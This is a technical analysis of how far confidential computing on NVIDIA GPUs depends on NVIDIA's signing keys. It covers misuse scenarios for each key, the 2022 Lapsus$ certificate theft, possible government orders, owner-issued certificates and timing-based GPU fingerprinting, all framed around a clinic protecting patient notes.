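1. The clinic believes its notes will go to a protected GPU because its software has checked a set of signatures.
2. Every signature about the GPU leads back to a key that NVIDIA controls or put into a chip.
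3. Anyone who can use those keys can make an unprotected device pass the checks.
4. The notes are therefore only as private as NVIDIA's keys are secure.

The clinic's trust in the GPU does depend on NVIDIA's signatures, although Apple claims a second root of trust for its own service. But NVIDIA's keys do different jobs, and some would be of little use to an attacker on their own. An attacker with a false certificate would still have to get the notes sent to the false device, a step missing from the argument. Notes can also leak without anyone misusing an NVIDIA key.

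### What an attacker could do with each key

The table assumes that an attacker can use one key and that all the others are safe.

| Key | What the attacker could falsely claim | GPUs affected | What could still expose the lie | How NVIDIA could withdraw the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device authority (provisioner) | A device with no NVIDIA chip is a genuine GPU in confidential mode | No real ones, but any number of fakes could pass | The clinic's own list of approved GPU keys, or a second root of trust | Revoke the authority's certificate, which also fails every genuine GPU it certified |
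| One GPU's identity key | A fake device is this GPU, with good firmware and settings | One, although several fakes could share its identity | The same GPU turning up in two places | Revoke the GPU's certificate, after which the real GPU fails too |
| Firmware signing | Altered firmware comes from NVIDIA | Potentially every GPU that accepts the key | Measurements that do not match the RIMs | Release new firmware and make GPUs refuse the old, which is hard if the chip has the key fixed in hardware |
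| RIM signing | Bad measurements are the expected ones | Those with the driver or VBIOS version in the false RIM | Secure boot, which still refuses unsigned firmware, or an earlier copy of the RIM | Revoke the RIM certificate, which also fails genuine GPUs that depend on it |
| OCSP signing | A revoked certificate is still good | Only those that NVIDIA has revoked, or whose RIMs it has revoked | The clinic's own list of revoked devices | Replace the key, but verifiers may accept the old one until its certificate expires |
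| NRAS token signing | NVIDIA's verifier passed a device that it never checked | None needed; every customer that relies on NRAS is exposed | A local verifier that checks the raw evidence | Withdraw the key and get customers' software to stop accepting it |

The device authority's key is the most dangerous to the clinic because whoever holds it can fabricate a GPU's identity and all the evidence for it. NVIDIA's revocation service might expose the fake by returning "unknown" for a certificate NVIDIA never issued. The clinic can't count on this, because the OCSP standard allows a service to return "good" for any certificate it hasn't revoked.

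Someone with the root key could create new device authorities. Revocation would not help, because verifiers trust their stored copy of the root certificate without checking whether it has been revoked. NVIDIA would have to send every customer new verification software with a new root certificate. It could then recertify its existing model authorities, so the GPUs would not need new certificates. Customers who kept the old software would remain exposed.

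The damage from a stolen firmware-signing key depends on which firmware it signs. If the altered firmware starts late, the GPU records its hash before it starts, and the hash will not match the RIM. Altered firmware that starts early and helps produce the attestation report could falsify the measurements. The GPU would then have a different attestation key, but a verifier would detect the alteration only if it compared the firmware identifier with a list of approved ones. NVIDIA describes no such comparison for GPUs.

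A RIM-signing key alone is much less useful to an attacker, because the GPU still will not run firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. An attacker who also had the firmware-signing key could get malicious firmware to run and pass the comparison. Separate keys therefore protect customers only if a single theft or corrupt employee cannot expose several of them.

None of these keys can decrypt notes that the clinic has already sent to a real GPU, because the CVM and the GPU agree on a new secret for each session and NVIDIA's authorities never have it. Someone who steals a key can only deceive the clinic in later sessions, so the harm depends on how soon NVIDIA discovers the theft.

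### Three attempts to read the clinic's notes

Suppose a nurse wants to send a patient's notes to a CVM with an H100, and the operator, who has no NVIDIA key, wants to read them. The operator connects the CVM to a program that imitates an H100. The program has no valid certificate, so the clinic's software rejects it and doesn't send the notes. Forwarding the verifier's requests to a real H100 also fails, provided that the software ties the GPU's report to its own encrypted session.

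This protection depends on the CPU, because an operator who forged the CPU's report, as in the TEE.fail attack, could read the notes without an NVIDIA key.

Now suppose the operator is honest, but someone else can use the key of an NVIDIA provisioner authority. This could be an NVIDIA employee, a thief or an official with a court order. They can give a fake GPU a valid certificate, but the nurse's notes still go to a real H100 in the operator's data center. To get the notes, the attacker has to divert the clinic's connection to their own server, with the fake GPU attached. The CPU check would not necessarily stop this, because a genuine AMD CPU in that server would correctly report that the approved software was running. But to in effect take the operator's place, the attacker also has to defeat whatever else identifies the service to the clinic, such as its ordinary web certificate.

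NVIDIA's software is an exception. The CVM contains NVIDIA's driver and the closed CUDA software, which can handle the notes before they are encrypted for the GPU. If someone inserted malicious code into an official release, an honest operator might install it as a routine update. The code could then send the notes out over any network connection the CVM allows. This attacker needs access to NVIDIA's release process rather than a forged GPU.

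Finally, suppose the dishonest operator and the person with the provisioner key work together. The operator attaches a fake GPU with a valid certificate. The CPU's report is genuine, and the approved software checks the fake GPU as intended, finds nothing wrong, agrees on keys with it and sends it the notes. The fake GPU can pass the notes to an ordinary GPU and return a good summary, so the nurse has no reason to suspect anything.

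The conditions for exposure can be written as a formula:

exposure = *L* or (*R* and (*N* or *C* or *V*))

| Symbol | Condition |
|---|---|
| *L* | Software inside the CVM leaks the notes |
| *R* | The attacker controls where the notes go |
| *N* | The attacker can use a suitable NVIDIA key or a key extracted from a GPU |
| *C* | The attacker can forge the CPU's evidence |
| *V* | The service fails to check the GPU properly |

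WhatsApp's software met condition *V* before its launch, when it did not request a GPU report. Its optional web search is a deliberate, limited form of *L*.

Some invented figures show how much *N* matters. Say that an attacker already controls where the notes go, and has a 0.1% chance of getting a usable NVIDIA key, a 5% chance of forging the CPU's evidence and a 2% chance of finding a flaw in the service's GPU check. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

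1 − (0.999 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 6.99%

Perfect key custody at NVIDIA would lower this only to 6.90%. But if CPU makers and service developers reduced their figures to 0.1%, NVIDIA's keys would account for about a third of the remaining risk.

The calculation covers only one service, so it understates the importance of NVIDIA's authorities. A technician with an interposer can attack only the servers within reach, whereas someone with one stolen provisioner key could certify fake GPUs that pass as genuine at any service that trusts NVIDIA's root.

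NVIDIA's deployment advice also treats the GPU as one condition among several. In its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the policy for releasing a decryption key covers the state of the CPU as well as the GPU's RIM, and someone must register the hash of the guest image before production use. An NVIDIA profile for CVMs also excludes remote login and an administrator's command line, either of which could let a person read the notes while every signature remained valid.

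### Where NVIDIA keeps its authorities' keys

The most specific public information concerns the switch trays in NVIDIA's rack systems. NVIDIA describes three levels of authority above the key in each tray:

| Authority | Where NVIDIA keeps it |
|---|---|
| Identity root | An internal service called "ISS ORCA" stores and manages it |
| TPM identity authority | In "ISS DLM", at NVIDIA's headquarters |
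| Provisioning authorities | Several for each manufacturing facility |

NVIDIA does not spell out the abbreviations. The arrangement is sensible because it keeps the most powerful keys away from the factories. But customers learn from it where the keys are and little about how NVIDIA protects them. They would also want to know whether the keys are in tamper-resistant hardware, how many people must approve a signature, who holds the backup copies and whether anyone reviews the signing records.

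The factory keys are probably the most exposed, because NVIDIA can't keep them offline and there are many more of them than roots. NVIDIA also relies on other companies for much of its manufacturing, so some of these keys may be in buildings it doesn't own.

NVIDIA's page on switch trays does not cover GPUs, but the H100's certificate chain has similar levels, so NVIDIA may well keep the GPU keys similarly. This is an inference, because Gu and colleagues studied the GPU and its software, not how NVIDIA stores its keys.

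NVIDIA calls the switch trays' root "common", which might mean that it also serves other products. The published names don't show whether it does. NVIDIA calls the root "Nvidia Identity Root CA" on its page about TPM certificates, but lists a root called "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA" on the fingerprint page for the newer switch trays. These may be two roots or two names for one. Either way, a customer cannot assume that NVIDIA's statements about the trays' root also apply to the H100's.

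The NVIDIA Device Identity Services website has sections for certificate policies and PKI guidance, and the clinic should start there if it wants firm commitments. A certificate policy usually states how an authority stores its keys, who can use them and how often the authority is audited. The clinic should check that any commitment covers the GPU authorities by name, because the site serves several product lines.

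Outside audits are the usual way to check such commitments. Browser makers require regular audits of the authorities that issue website certificates, but they have no such influence over a manufacturer's private device authorities, whose certificates browsers do not use. The two audits of WhatsApp's service covered Meta's system, and NCC Group left the chipmakers' key management out of its review. In an August 2025 blog post about chip security, NVIDIA lists "independent validation" among its methods but does not name an auditor or a report.

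### The 2022 theft of signing keys

Attackers who broke into NVIDIA's network on February 23, 2022 stole signing keys, though none known to certify GPUs. Arghire reported in *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack* that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and apparently demanded $1 million. The group took email addresses and password hashes for about 71,300 accounts and cracked many of the passwords. NVIDIA confirmed to SecurityWeek that the attackers had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information".

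The stolen material also included two code-signing certificates, which identify NVIDIA as the developer of Windows software. A certificate is public, so stealing one is harmless unless the thief also has its private key. The thieves must have had at least one private key, because malware with valid NVIDIA signatures soon appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, this malware included password-stealing tools, a rootkit and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency.

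The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. Microsoft had exempted drivers with certificates issued before July 29, 2015, so that old devices would keep working. All the malware that researchers had found by then used the certificate that expired in 2014. Blocking that certificate risked disabling genuine old NVIDIA drivers.

NVIDIA would face the same trade-off if it revoked a provisioner authority. Intel's sample result suggests that B200 certificates never expire. If so, expiry might give even less protection than it did in 2022.

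Discovery could also take longer. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* explains that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone finds and reports malware signed with it. Security companies collect malware from millions of computers, so they have a good chance of finding a bad signature, but a fake GPU's certificate might be sent only to one clinic's verifier.

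The theft shows that NVIDIA had left usable private keys within reach of intruders years after their certificates expired, but it is limited evidence of how NVIDIA keeps its GPU keys. The thieves took old keys for Windows software, which companies often guard less carefully than a root authority. These accounts contain no evidence that the thieves reached the authorities for GPUs. NVIDIA also said that it strengthened its network afterwards, and its practices may have improved a great deal since 2022.

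The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the attackers' methods in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), which covers attacks on dozens of organizations. The board found that the group was not working for a state and that some members were juveniles. They tricked employees, bought stolen passwords and took over phone numbers to intercept login codes. Companies with several mature layers of defense resisted better. The board asked how the well-funded companies that failed to stop this group would fare against a government's hackers. Government hackers are the most likely to want a GPU authority's key.

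### Denials of backdoors and the question of government orders

A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's security. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, responded in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

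The denial concerns features of the chips. It is categorical, and proof that it was false would badly damage NVIDIA. But someone who misused a provisioner authority would not need a backdoor, because they could issue a certificate containing a false statement while every real GPU worked as designed. The clinic would need a different promise from NVIDIA, that it will never certify a device it did not make and will tell customers if anyone else does.

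Reber also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to its keys through an escrow system, and Reber argues that this created a central weakness that adversaries could exploit. Part of this criticism applies to NVIDIA's authorities, since they are also a central point of trust. But NVIDIA's keys are much less dangerous because they can only be used to certify devices, while Clipper's escrowed keys were meant to decrypt users' messages.

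Instead of stealing a key, a government could order NVIDIA to use it. Two American cases, neither involving NVIDIA, show what such an order might look like. In 2013, a court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to surrender the private keys that protected its users' connections, and its founder shut the service down. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write special software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the request after it got into the phone another way, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. It is therefore uncertain whether an American court could make a chipmaker certify a false device.

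Reber writes that established law "requires companies to fix vulnerabilities — not create them". This is a company's policy argument, not a legal ruling. He was arguing against American proposals to require remote controls in GPUs, so NVIDIA evidently takes the possibility of new legal requirements seriously.

An order to NVIDIA alone would lead to the clinic's second case, in which the notes still go to a real H100. A government that also had power over the cloud operator could order both companies to cooperate. The clinic can make this harder by choosing an operator in another country, though this may cost more and bring the notes under that country's laws. If NVIDIA's GPU certificate authorities are spread across factories, as its switch-tray certificate authorities are, the laws of the countries with those factories matter too.

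A government with power over the operator may prefer to bypass NVIDIA and attack the CPU's memory or order the service to change its software. These methods involve fewer people outside the data center than an order to NVIDIA, which would require some of its staff to sign a certificate for a GPU that does not exist.

### What would reduce the dependence on NVIDIA

NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to protect its keys, because its confidential computing customers would leave if they stopped trusting it. This incentive costs the clinic nothing and is good evidence that NVIDIA's management would not knowingly approve false certificates for profit. It is weaker protection against a thief, a bribed employee or a secret order. It also depends on the chance of getting caught, which may be low for a single false certificate.

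NVIDIA could also keep each authority's key in a hardware security module, which signs data but doesn't let anyone copy the key out. A thief would then need continuing access to the module. But the module would still sign a certificate for a fake GPU if an employee with the right permissions requested it. Requiring several people to approve each request is practical for a root that signs a few times a year, but not for a factory that certifies thousands of devices.

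CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a factory can automate part of this check. Caliptra is an open design for the security core of data-center chips. The factory's test equipment prompts the new chip for a certificate request, and the chip adds an HMAC, a code that requires a shared secret to compute. A hardware security module checks the code before it approves the certificate, so sending it a public key alone is not enough. The code is some evidence that a real chip made the request, but the factory must also protect the shared secret.

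Customers can avoid relying on the key that signs NRAS tokens by running NVIDIA's local verifier, with or without Trust Outpost, but this may make false device certificates harder to detect. NRAS receives the certificates of every GPU it checks, so NVIDIA could compare them with its production records and notice one for a GPU it never made. A local verifier sends NVIDIA only revocation queries and requests for RIMs, which contain less information. Public logs of every device certificate would let customers and researchers look for false ones too, but the logs would also reveal roughly how many GPUs NVIDIA makes.

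### Certificates from the GPU's owner

A data center can certify its own devices after it receives them. Its verifiers then check attestations against the data center's root instead of the manufacturer's. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, is drafting a specification for this with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. The process has four main steps:

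1. The owner asks the device which identity keys it has and chooses one.
2. The device sends a certificate request for this key, together with a nonce from the owner and a signature from a key that the manufacturer has already certified.
3. The owner checks the manufacturer's certificate chain and any other evidence that the device is genuine, such as delivery records.
4. The owner signs a new certificate and stores it on the device, next to the manufacturer's.

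The extra signature in the request matters because an ordinary certificate request shows only that someone has the private key, not that the key is inside a particular device.

The owner still has to trust the manufacturer's authorities, but only on the day the owner issues the certificate. If a thief steals an NVIDIA provisioner key a year later, the thief's fake GPUs will not have certificates from the owner, and verifiers that trust only the owner's root will reject them. The existing GPUs can stay in service. However, the owner has to run its own certificate authority and guard that authority's keys at least as well as NVIDIA guards its own.

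This works well for a company that buys its own GPUs. The GPUs the clinic uses belong to the cloud operator, which the clinic does not trust. A dishonest operator with its own authority could certify a fake GPU without NVIDIA's help, so the clinic would be worse off accepting the operator's certificate in place of NVIDIA's.

The draft also allows a tenant, a customer that leases the device, to issue a certificate. The clinic could certify the H100 it rents and would then notice if the operator later replaced it. But the clinic has never seen the GPU, so if the operator attached a convincing fake on the first day, the clinic would certify the fake. More simply, the clinic could save the GPU's public identity key after the first successful check and require the same key afterwards. Both methods are inconvenient in a cloud, where the clinic may get a different GPU each time it starts a server.

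In Caliptra, the owner can program random data into the chip's fuses on delivery, and the chip derives a second identity key from this data and its factory secret. Someone who copied the factory secret cannot calculate the second key without the owner's data. If NVIDIA's GPUs worked this way, it would matter much less whether the factory had destroyed every copy of their original keys.

If the owner certifies a key that the device derives from its firmware, a firmware update changes the key and the certificate stops working. The draft calls this deactivation. Unlike a revoked certificate, a deactivated one works again if someone restores the old firmware. To ban a vulnerable version permanently, the owner needs a separate revocation list, which the draft leaves out of scope.

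The draft is unfinished, and its sections on confidential computing and on discovering a device's keys contain only "TODO". It also builds on SPDM 1.3, whereas NVIDIA's GPU reports use SPDM 1.1.

NVIDIA supports the idea in some products but not others. The ConnectX-9 network adapter lets customers store their own certificate chains in spare slots, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. But for NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips, its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* rules out attestation certificates from anyone but NVIDIA. Neither document covers the identity key inside an H100 or B200, so the clinic would have to ask NVIDIA whether those GPUs accept a customer's certificate.

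### Timing fingerprints

A customer can also try to recognize a GPU by its physical behavior, without using a manufacturer's key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes one such method. A GPU contains many small processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), at different distances from each part of the memory. The paper's program measures how many clock cycles each SM takes to read from a set of memory locations. The resulting table is the GPU's fingerprint, and a verifier can check a short summary of it without having a GPU.

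They tested the method on five rented GPUs. The program took 358 fingerprints of an RTX 5090, a consumer model, while it ran at full load for six hours. The fingerprint stayed stable, with a typical variation of 0.09 cycles in an SM's timing and a correlation of more than 0.9997 between the first fingerprint and every later one.

To test whether fingerprints differ between chips, the researchers compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation model. A program correctly identified which GPU each of the 358 SMs belonged to, using only that SM's timing pattern. This was easier than distinguishing two GPUs of the same model, because the two products have different numbers of SMs and different amounts of cache. The clinic needs to distinguish one H100 from another, which the researchers did not test. They rely on earlier studies for that.

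The method did reveal differences between GPU generations:

| GPU | SMs | Pattern in the timings |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | No division |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles between them |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74, with a delay of 30 cycles between them |

The B200 consists of two chips in one package, and the delay is the time it takes to read across the boundary between them. A customer could use these patterns to check whether a provider had substituted an older model.

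The researchers also estimated where each machine was. A signal in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of the speed of light, *c*. If a computer at a known place gets a reply after time *t*, the machine can be no further away than

*r* = ½ · *t* · ⅔ · *c*

For the B200, the quickest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km. Measurements from 168 computers around the world put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and excluded all 11 false locations the researchers tried. They discarded one further measurement because it was physically impossible. A cruder test of a machine in Sofia did not exclude Reykjavik. An operator can delay replies to make a machine seem farther away, but cannot make them arrive sooner than physics allows.

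A fingerprint gives the clinic information that NVIDIA's certificates lack, but it is much weaker evidence against a dishonest operator. It shows that a GPU resembles the one the clinic measured earlier, so the clinic must be sure that the first GPU was genuine. The fingerprint also consists of ordinary measurements rather than a secret, and the GPU's own clock supplies the timings, so a fake GPU could report numbers copied from a real one. The published certificate formula includes hashes of the program, settings and results, but no fresh challenge from the verifier.

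A fingerprint also cannot show which firmware a GPU is running or whether its confidential mode is on. Alpay and Alpay consider NVIDIA's attestation stronger where it is available, and offer their method mainly for rented GPUs that lack it. The clinic could use fingerprinting as an extra test of whether its usual GPU has changed, but it would need a trusted first measurement of every GPU the operator assigns.
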